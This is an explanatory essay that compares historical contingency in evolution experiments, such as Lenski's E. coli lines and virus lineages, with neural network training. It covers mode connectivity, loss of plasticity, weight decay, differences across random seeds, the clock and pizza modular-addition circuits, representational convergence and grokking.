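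Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, tried to remove such differences before mixing small transformers. They reordered units and attention heads and rotated the lists of numbers that pass between layers, in ways that left each network's function unchanged. This reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For two six-layer language models, it reduced the barrier from 4.35 to 0.41, while reordering alone reduced it to 1.58. A barrier of 0.41 still makes the right next token about a third less likely on average, so the two language models weren't interchangeable part by part.

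Mode connectivity is good evidence against the idea that every training run ends in an isolated minimum surrounded by high loss. It is weaker evidence that training can improve a poor solution. Researchers construct the paths already knowing both ends, whereas gradient descent uses only the local slope, which is almost zero along a level path. The paths also mostly join solutions that are about equally good, so a much better solution could still lie behind a barrier.

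In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) report that earlier methods of finding a path between separately trained networks were unreliable, although their own method works on more kinds of network. In *The Gradient*, Saphra describes text classifiers that fell into separate clusters depending on the random seed. Networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which suggests that they were trapped, but some of the others moved to a cluster that handled new data better.

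### Parts that depend on earlier parts

Gradient descent lacks foresight in almost the same way that selection does. The gradient measures how a very small change to the parameters would affect the loss now. If a component would become useful only after another 10,000 steps, that future usefulness does not affect its current gradient.

Later components also come to rely on earlier ones. An attention head in the tenth layer takes input from earlier layers, and its weights are suited to the way those layers happen to encode information. If an early layer began to encode the same information differently, the head would stop working until its weights changed too. Embryos and the cortisol receptor show the same kind of entrenchment.

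Gradient descent, however, updates all the weights together, so an early layer and the components that use its output can shift slightly at the same time. The cortisol receptor could not change this way, because mutations usually arise one at a time. Training can therefore change an entrenched part gradually if each small joint shift lowers the loss. Replacing the part with a completely different one is harder, because a small amount of the replacement may not help components that have adapted to the original.

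Training also leaves less and less room for such changes. Many runs use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate slowly at first, then faster, and then slowly again as it approaches zero:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps and $\eta_0$ the highest learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps roughly measures how much further the weights can move. Halfway through the run, 18 per cent of the total remains, and with a tenth of the steps to go, only 0.16 per cent. The weights can still make small adjustments then, but a major reorganisation is unlikely. Lande's equation does not require populations to slow down on a fixed timetable like this.

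Each step of gradient descent depends on the current weights, the data and any running averages that the training method keeps, so past training affects the next step only through its effects on these. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested whether a summary of a small network's training history would still help to forecast how well it learns a new task. They compared the summary with detailed measurements of the network's current state. The summary didn't improve the forecasts, but the final test included only six training histories, so it could have detected only a large improvement.

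Hofmann and Mäder also showed that networks that behave identically can differ in their ability to learn. They multiplied the weights coming into some units by a constant and divided the outgoing weights by the same constant. For the kind of unit they used, this leaves every output of the network unchanged. Yet the altered networks responded differently to further training, and the difference grew with the size of the alteration.

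### Units that stop learning

A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every training example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights do not affect the loss, and neither do changes to its outgoing weights, which only multiply zero. The gradient for all these weights is therefore zero, and the unit stays inactive unless other parts of the network change its inputs.

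Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that such units can accumulate as a network learns one task after another. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new things, which is different from forgetting old ones. The team trained an image classifier on a long series of tasks. In each task, it learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88 per cent of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden features to learn.

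In a second experiment, the network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, because its earlier learning helped. By the end, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. This is close to a direct test of whether history has left a network worse off, because the comparison network has the same design and sees the same classes. However, the test measures how well the network learns next, and a network that has lost plasticity may still do its old tasks perfectly well.

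Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, reinitializes a network a few units at a time. It keeps a running score for each unit, equal to the size of the unit's activity times the total size of its outgoing weights. Periodically, it picks the unit with the lowest score in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit has no effect at first, so it can't disrupt what the network already does. The procedure also protects the new unit from replacement for a period, because its score starts at zero and the procedure would otherwise replace it at once. In one experiment, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 steps, and the network no longer lost plasticity.

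The fresh unit is rather like a spare copy of a gene, and Dohare and colleagues compare the method to variation and selection. They conclude that sustained learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their results don't quite establish this, because a penalty on large weights was enough to keep the network learning for at least 5,000 of the two-object tasks.

Language models usually train on a mixture of data instead of one task after another, so it was unclear how far this applied to them. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly cycled transformers through eight languages. The models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually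 learned more slowly, but the decline began later in larger models. It began after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters. Three small models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of task aren't necessary for the decline.

The team's formula for when the decline starts is

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

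where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. It predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both models are well beyond the sizes tested, so these figures are extrapolations. The changes were also small. The 314-million-parameter model's score on Vietnamese first improved by more than 1.5 per cent before it started to get worse.

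Some layers changed much more than the scores did. In a model with 53 million parameters, over 95 per cent of the feedforward units in the eighth layer became dormant, meaning that their activity was less than a hundredth of the layer's average. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, and its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, so dormant units can't fully explain the loss. They may also still matter to the model, since they rarely output exactly zero. Ablating them would test this.

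### What weight decay removes

An animal needs extra food to maintain an organ it doesn't use. Running an unused unit in a neural network takes electricity, but the loss doesn't measure electricity use, so gradient descent doesn't favor removing the unit. Weight decay is the closest equivalent to the food an unused organ requires.

In its usual form, decoupled weight decay, every step multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, separately from any change due to the loss. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a strength of 0.1, which they describe as common for language models. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight whose slope is zero shrinks by 0.003 per cent per step. Its half-life is

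$$\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda} = \frac{0.693}{0.0003\times0.1} \approx 23{,}100 \text{ steps}.$$

On a cosine schedule, weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. A weight that the network stops using shrinks to a fraction $e^{-\lambda S}$ of its size by the end of training, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient and $S$ is the sum of the remaining learning rates. If the learning rate falls from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, the full sum is 15. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight unused from the start therefore keeps $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22 per cent, of its size.

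| Steps completed when the network stops using the weight | Share of the weight left at the end | Share of the product of two such weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 5% |
| 25,000 | 46% | 21% |
| 50,000 | 76% | 58% |
| 75,000 | 96% | 93% |

The last column matters because information often passes through two sets of weights, one into a component and one out of it. If both shrink to 22 per cent, the component's effect can fall to 5 per cent. A component that the network stops using halfway through training still keeps more than half of its effect, and one that it stops using in the last quarter keeps almost all of it.

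These figures assume a slope of exactly zero, and a component that is very slightly useful may not decay at all. Adam divides each weight's average slope by the slope's typical size, so a small slope can have a large effect if it is consistent. At a decay strength of 0.1, a weight of 0.1 does not shrink on average if its average slope is 1 per cent of the typical size. Weight decay is therefore much better at removing useless components than slightly useful ones.

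Shrinking a weight also doesn't always shrink its effect. Most transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale a list of numbers to a standard size. If all the numbers in the list shrink by half, the layer doubles them again and the output stays the same. Shrinking the weights that produce those numbers does, however, affect how fast training changes those weights. *SingularClip* (2026) states that when the overall scale of a set of weights doesn't affect the output, multiplying the weights by $c$ divides their slopes by $c$, so halving them doubles their slopes.

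Whether an abandoned attention head loses its effect as its weights shrink depends on where the model applies normalisation. If the head adds its output to a residual stream shared with many other components, and their outputs keep their size, the head's share of the total falls and its effect fades. But some transformers also normalise each head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens it attends to. In these models, an abandoned head can keep attending to the same tokens however small its query and key weights become. A researcher who sees a clear attention pattern might then mistake the head for a working part, even if its output weights have shrunk to almost nothing.

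### What to expect in trained networks

Training runs that differ only in their random seeds should often reach about the same loss with different internal arrangements, because many arrangements work equally well and an early lead for one can become permanent. Some of the differences will be trivial, like the order of the units in a layer, so researchers comparing runs need to account for those before calling any difference contingent.

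Large networks should be less likely than evolving populations to get stuck in a much worse state than they could have reached, because they can move in many directions, their loss can rise briefly during training, and low-loss paths connect many of their solutions. Small networks and very long training runs are more at risk. Training may not remove waste that doesn't affect the loss. If a network uses three attention heads for a job that one could do with the same loss, the only pressure towards the simpler arrangement comes from weight decay, which favours smaller weights rather than fewer heads.

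Whether leftovers survive should depend mainly on how much weight decay follows after the network stops using them. A circuit that memorised examples early in a long run has time to fade, but one that becomes useless during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, has hardly any. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, an abandoned weight would keep 99.9 per cent of its size.

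## Historical contingency: rerunning evolution and rerunning training

The most direct way to test whether a structure is contingent is to rerun its history. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould imagined doing this for all of life, which he called replaying life's tape. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again and regretted that nobody could perform the experiment. Biologists have since performed it on a small scale, mostly with microbes, and machine learning researchers can do it with any network they have the resources to train twice.

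### Two meanings of contingency

The philosopher John Beatty noticed that Gould had described two different experiments. In one, evolution runs again from exactly the same conditions, and any difference in the outcome is due to chance. In the other, someone changes a small early detail to see how much depends on it. Blount and colleagues connect the first experiment with one meaning of contingency, that an outcome can be unpredictable even from an identical start, and the second with another, that an outcome can depend on particular earlier events.

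Unpredictability and dependence on earlier events are separate properties. A spin of a roulette wheel is unpredictable but doesn't depend on earlier spins, while whether a cake rises depends predictably on whether the baker added baking powder. In evolution the two properties usually occur together, because a mutation that arises by chance can change which later mutations are useful.

Biologists use three main designs to study contingency in the laboratory, and each has a counterpart in training.

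| Design | With microbes | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | Grow several populations from one ancestor in the same conditions | Train several networks that differ only in their seed |
| Analytic replay | Restart a population from samples frozen at different times | Restart training from different checkpoints with a new data order |
| Historical difference | Grow populations in different conditions, then move them all to the same one | Train networks on different early data, then on the same data |

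Retraining a network with a new seed is a less exact replay than growing populations from a single ancestor, because the training runs usually start from different initial weights.

### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day since then, his laboratory has moved a hundredth of each population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The populations double between six and seven times to grow back, and they have now passed 80,000 generations (Zion, Katz and Hershberg, 2024, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*). Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, which it can revive later.

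All 12 populations have evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness, and most have reached very similar fitness. Many of the helpful mutations are in the same genes across populations, though rarely at the same DNA letter. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. The populations also differ considerably in how well they grow on foods other than glucose, an ability that was not under selection in these flasks.

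Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments and found that outcomes often repeat to some degree, but that populations differ more in their traits than in their fitness, and more in their genes than in their traits. This pattern is qualitative, because the experiments were too varied for a formal statistical summary. We would expect it if many combinations of mutations lead to similar fitness.

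Lenski's experiment also produced an exception. The flasks contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other 11 has evolved this ability.

One possible explanation was a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any flask. The other was that the population had first picked up one or more mutations that made the new ability possible. Blount and his colleagues tested these explanations by replaying the population's evolution thousands of times from 16 points in its frozen record. Citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so something had changed by then that made it more likely.

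Later work found a more complicated history. The ability to use citrate would have been slightly helpful to the original ancestor, but mutations for using glucose were spreading so fast that a rare citrate user couldn't compete. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. After further changes, it became slightly helpful again. By then, rival mutations were no longer sweeping through the population, so the citrate users lasted long enough to improve. The timing mattered as well as the mutation, as with Dawkins's bats and feathers.

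Citrate use is contingent in both senses, since it appeared in one of 12 identical flasks and depended on earlier mutations. The other 11 populations are also suboptimal at using the available food, because a population descended from the same ancestor evolved to use the citrate they leave unused.

Dependence on earlier events doesn't always make evolution unpredictable. Zion and colleagues sealed five populations of *E. coli* off from new food in July 2015, and the bacteria have lived on the remains of dead ones ever since. The team read the DNA of 637 clones from the first six years. Leaving out lineages with raised mutation rates, about 88.5 per cent of mutations were in places that had mutated in at least two of the five populations, although those places make up only 5.7 per cent of the genome. Yet about a third of these repeatedly mutated places tended to mutate together with some other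 place, and usually one of the two came first. The likely explanation is that one mutation made the other useful. If so, the populations went through similar histories in which later steps depended on earlier ones. (This is evidence from association. A stronger test would remove the earlier mutation and see whether the later one still helps.)

### Different pasts and the same present

Historical-difference experiments test how long the effects of an earlier environment last. Michael Travisano, Lenski and their colleagues took a clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and fed them maltose, another sugar, for 1,000 generations. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at the start, but their descendants soon became much more alike.

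Viruses gave a similar result. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) took 60 lineages of a plant virus that had spent 15 rounds of infection in different host plants and put them all through 15 more rounds in tobacco. Afterwards, a lineage's earlier ability to infect a plant no longer predicted its present ability in three of the four host species, and predicted it only weakly in the fourth. But 68 of the 94 mutations from the first phase remained, so the virus's history was still recorded in its genes even though it had little effect on performance. Some of those mutations may be harmless, in which case selection would not have acted to remove them.

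In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) kept 16 populations of *E. coli* in four different environments for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to a fifth. After another 1,000 generations, the populations' fitness and growth rate still depended on their earlier environment. Those that had lived on acetate ended up fitter than those that had lived on gluconate, although the two groups had similar fitness when they entered the new environment. But which genes mutated during the second phase did not depend on the earlier environment.

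This looks like a weak counterexample to the pattern that fitness repeats more reliably than genetic changes do. The genetic comparison covered only 31 new mutations, too few to detect anything but a strong effect. The populations also still carried different mutations from the first phase, so similar new mutations did not give them similar genomes. Blount and colleagues conclude from such experiments that selection can erase some effects of past evolution, but less so the longer populations have been apart and the more their environments have differed.

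### The same data with different seeds

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports something close to a parallel replay with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The study compared many copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on the same examples. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

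In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks whether the same words appear will accept both conclusions. Most of the copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but some did much worse on sentences chosen to detect word-matching.

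The copies fell into two clusters on the loss landscape. The loss stayed low when the team mixed the weights of two copies from the same cluster, but rose when the copies came from different clusters. Copies that matched words were mostly in one cluster, while those that used sentence structure were mostly in the other. A difference in the order of units doesn't seem to explain the gap between clusters, because the best alignment the team could find left the order unchanged. A similar pair of clusters appeared among copies that learned to recognise duplicate questions. Saphra, a member of the team, described in *The Gradient* how these copies became increasingly attached to their clusters.

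The word-matching copies were suboptimal on the test for word-matching, because other copies with the same design and data did better. But the other cluster more often used a different shortcut, accepting any complete phrase from the first sentence as true. A model using this shortcut would treat "the dog barked" as following from "If the dog barked, the cat ran." The clusters also differed somewhat in average performance on ordinary sentences, so the split was slightly detectable without special tests.

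### When a run commits itself

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on image classifiers similar to Blount's on frozen bacteria. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. Then they mixed the copies' weights in various proportions. If the error never rose by as much as two percentage points, they called the network stable, meaning that the remaining randomness no longer affected which region of the landscape the network ended up in.

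Only the smallest network was stable when they made the copies before any training. Mixtures of the other networks' copies did no better than guessing. These networks became stable early in training. ResNet-20, a small classifier, did so after 2,000 of its 63,000 steps (3 per cent), and ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, after about 20 per cent. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. The team ruled this out for two networks by giving every copy a full-length run regardless of when it was made, and the results hardly changed.

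So chance events early in training can determine which region a network reaches, much as events before generation 20,000 affected the chance of citrate use. But for image classifiers, the difference between regions may be trivial. Juneja and colleagues note that other studies of image classifiers mostly find a single shared region once the units are matched up, as Theus and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Early training may fix little more than the order of the units. The BERT copies show that the region a network reaches can also affect its behaviour. They also show that networks with the same pretrained weights can still end up in different regions, because fine-tuning on a new task can lead to more than one.

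### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. Researchers can study this in detail with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 plus 3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 as the divisor.

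Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier that a network could solve the task with the *clock* algorithm, which treats numbers as angles and adds them. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The angles add up to 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, and 1 is at 30 degrees.

The *pizza* algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, that point is at an angle of 15 degrees, measured at the centre. Every other pair that adds up to 1 has its halfway point on the same line through the centre, at 15 or 195 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 30 degrees again. The network therefore only has to work out which line the point is on, which is like finding the slice of pizza that a piece of pepperoni is on.

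For inputs $a$ and $b$, the two algorithms give each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores are highest when $c$ is the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are, and is close to zero when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point is then so near the centre that it is hard to tell which line it is on. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent with three. A clock network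 with three circles answered every question correctly.

The clock algorithm has to multiply numbers from the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which feedforward units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues built transformers with attention strengths ranging from none to normal and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Most of the variation is therefore due to the network's design, which makes the experiment less like a replay of one history and more like one of Blount and colleagues' examples from nature. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of wood, but because their anatomy differs, woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger.

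Chance still plays a part, since Zhong and colleagues report that networks also differed across random seeds. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and also got every test question right. Because the clock and pizza algorithms both reach perfect accuracy, a network's use of one rather than the other is not evidence that it is suboptimal.

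Pizza networks also contained a possible leftover. In one network, each of the three main circles had a companion that worked best on the pairs where that circle performed worst. The main circles alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy, the companions alone 16.7 per cent, and all six together 100 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early to compensate for the main circles' weaknesses, then lost most of their importance as weight decay pruned the network. The companions still seem to be of some use, since including them raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

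Whether the clock and the pizza count as different also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The networks can only approximate this because 59 is prime. One group of units might respond to roughly every fourth number and another group to numbers at a different spacing, and together they pick out the answer. Clock and pizza networks both do this, although their individual units compute different things.

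### Language models across seeds

Language models don't all settle into the same predictions either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models from different seeds at many checkpoints. They measured the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities that two models give to the same next token. If one model gives "tea" 80 per cent and "coffee" 20 per cent, and the other gives each 50 per cent, $D$ is about 0.19. It is zero if they agree exactly.

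The models' predictions started out nearly uniform, became much more alike, then diverged sharply, and finally converged again slowly. Larger models converged again faster, and the smaller ones never converged again. Predictions from different seeds also agreed sooner and more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

Common words make up most of the text, so they have a large effect on the loss. Bedhomme and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier evolution experiments, where history had less effect on the traits that determined fitness than on traits that mattered little to it. But the measurement covers only the models' outputs, and two models can make the same predictions with different circuits.

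### A change of early data

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) comes closest to a historical-difference experiment in neural networks. Each pair of networks started with identical weights. One learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while its partner learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order. Without this common phase, the networks would have differed simply because each had forgotten much of what it learned first.

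Mutlu compared the networks' inner layers with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two networks' activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and with each column's average subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert},$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the networks treat the same images as similar to the same degree, and it doesn't change if the units are in a different order. The history score is 1 minus the average CKA of two inner layers, so a score of zero would mean that the measure detects no difference.

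Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 updates. Their average history score was still 0.139, and the paired networks disagreed on 3.1 per cent of images. Since each network misclassified at most 3 per cent of images, the two must have made mostly different mistakes.

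Five pairs then trained for 50,000 updates. Their average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 at the end. By then, their accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average. Mutlu doesn't claim that the difference grows, because the sample is too small, but it showed no sign of fading.

The result didn't depend on learning separate sets of digits. In another five pairs, the networks saw all ten digits throughout but learned upright and sideways images in opposite orders, and the score was 0.162 when they matched. Mutlu also tried units that let through a small fraction of negative input, so that they can't go silent and stop learning. With these units, the score after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115, and it was lower in all five pairs. The standard test for such paired results gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. Units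 that stop learning may therefore explain part of the difference, but most of it remained without them.

The difference seems to have done little harm. Mutlu froze each network and trained a simple new classifier on the activity of one inner layer. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, networks with the two training histories did almost equally well. With 50 examples of each, the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first did better by about 0.6 percentage points.

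### How much Mutlu's result supports

Mutlu's experiment is good evidence that small networks can keep a trace of their early training, but Mutlu doesn't report how much two networks differ when they learn the digits in the same order from different seeds. That comparison would help to explain the trace. If such pairs also score about 0.14, reversing the order has no special effect, and almost any early disturbance sends training to a different arrangement, which would be contingency in the sense of unpredictability. If they score much lower, the order itself matters.

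The results for the classifiers trained on 50 examples are weak evidence that it does. When Mutlu averaged over five repeats, the networks that began with 0 to 4 did better in 15 of 20 pairs, whereas random disturbances would help each history about equally often. The evidence is weak because Mutlu tried four different numbers of examples and the advantage was clear at only one of them.

The networks were also trained without weight decay, which is the main way training removes what a network doesn't use. With Mutlu's learning rate and momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005, a common strength for image classifiers, would shrink an unused weight to about four millionths of its size in 50,000 updates. How much of the trace this would remove depends on how much of the trace is in weights that the network still uses. The 50,000 updates are also a less severe test than they sound, because they amount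 to 128 passes through the same 50,000 images. A small network probably gets nearly all of those images right long before the end, and after that the slopes are close to zero and the weights change little.

This is one author's work on a simple task and a very small network. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in a large language model, where the training data are far more varied and each example usually appears only a few times.

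### The case for convergence

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that large networks converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they improve, however they began. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, and they applied it even to models that have different designs or that learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. If they are right, much of what is contingent in small networks might disappear in large ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but adds that there is no agreement about what the models are converging on.

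How similar two networks appear depends heavily on the measure. CKA compares the overall layout of their activity, while other measures count how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores can be higher in larger models for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. They estimated this effect by shuffling the data, and corrected for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction similarity largely stopped increasing with model size on CKA and other measures of overall layout, but still increased on nearest-neighbour measures. On this view, as models improve, they become more alike in placing a photograph of a spaniel next to one of a terrier, but not in how far apart they place the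 two.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that the correction itself can remove the trend because of how it handles the highest score among many layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall layout converges.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike while processing their input and less alike once they began to settle on an answer. Models with random weights were more similar than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, so a high CKA score needn't reflect anything the models have learned. This objection doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about whether better trained models are more alike than worse trained ones.

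Mutlu's matched pairs had an average CKA of about 0.86, almost the same as the score for these untrained models. The networks are too different to compare directly, but the similar scores show that a CKA score means little without a baseline.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The question of contingency is whether different histories lead to the same features, which doesn't require that inference. But large language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so some of their agreement may come from shared history, just as all vertebrates have an inverted retina because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

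### The levels at which outcomes repeat

Whether training "repeats" therefore has no single answer. It depends on what one compares.

| What one compares | How far it repeats | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or accuracy | Usually very well | Most of these experiments |
| Answers to ordinary inputs | Mostly, with some disagreement | Mutlu; Fehlauer and colleagues |
| Answers to unusual inputs | Sometimes poorly | Juneja and colleagues |
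| Features | Nearest neighbours fairly well, overall layout disputed | *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*; Shi and colleagues |
| Algorithm | Varies with design and seed, less so in an abstract description | Zhong and colleagues |
| Individual weights | Hardly at all without matching units | Frankle and colleagues |

This resembles the decline in repeatability from fitness to traits to genes in evolution experiments, and part of the reason is logical. Two networks with the same design and weights must give the same answers and so have the same loss, but many sets of weights give the same answers, and many sets of answers give the same loss. Networks can therefore differ in their weights and still have the same loss.

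Of the things that vary between training runs, behaviour on unusual inputs matters most in practice. Training doesn't measure it, so nothing makes it the same in every run, just as nothing in Lenski's experiment made his bacterial populations alike on foods they never encountered. A network's standard test score doesn't show how it will behave on unusual inputs.

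## Candidate leftovers in trained networks

The companion circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Researchers have described several other candidates, mostly in image classifiers or toy models (small networks that learn artificial tasks). The exception is a group of attention heads in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. These heads seem to have changed function rather than lost it.

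### A memorising circuit and its removal

Some networks first memorise their training examples and learn the rule behind them only much later, a pattern called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tracked this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. It got the rest right only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

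The finished network used the clock algorithm with five circles. On a training pair, memorising and calculating give the same answer, so accuracy can't show which the network is doing. Nanda and colleagues therefore split the network's output into waves of different frequencies. The clock circuit's output is almost entirely at five frequencies, one for each circle, while a memorised answer is spread over all frequencies. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the clock circuit works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on training pairs when those five are removed, so it is low only if the network has memorised the pairs.

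| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | still high |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The clock circuit had formed well before the network did well on new pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which found the same three phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations, explains that good performance on new inputs requires both the general solution and the absence of memorised answers. Late in circuit formation, the memorising circuit was therefore a harmful vestige. The clock circuit could handle the training pairs alone, and the memorising circuit worsened performance on new pairs.

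Weight decay then removed the memorising circuit, because memorising takes larger weights than calculating. At this experiment's learning rate of 0.001 and decay strength of 1, an unused weight halves every 693 steps, more than 30 times as fast as at common language-model settings. Each epoch was a single step, so an unused weight would shrink to 1 per cent of its size during the clean-up alone. We shouldn't expect old circuits to disappear so thoroughly from a language model.

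The memorising circuit doesn't seem to have been a scaffold that the network needed to learn the clock algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues gave networks enough training data, the loss on new pairs fell together with the loss on training pairs, which suggests that a network can learn the algorithm without a long stage of memorisation first.

The network still had some unhelpful structure after 40,000 epochs. When the team removed everything except the key waves from the output, the loss fell by 70 per cent, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$. The extra waves are more likely a by-product of the clock circuit's own units, which only approximate the waves they need, than remains of the memorising circuit. When the team kept just the useful terms in each unit's activity, the loss fell by 77 per cent, and any weights that nothing used would have decayed to practically zero by then.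 The extra waves are strictly suboptimal, but they matter very little, since the network already gave the right answer all but about one part in four million of the probability.

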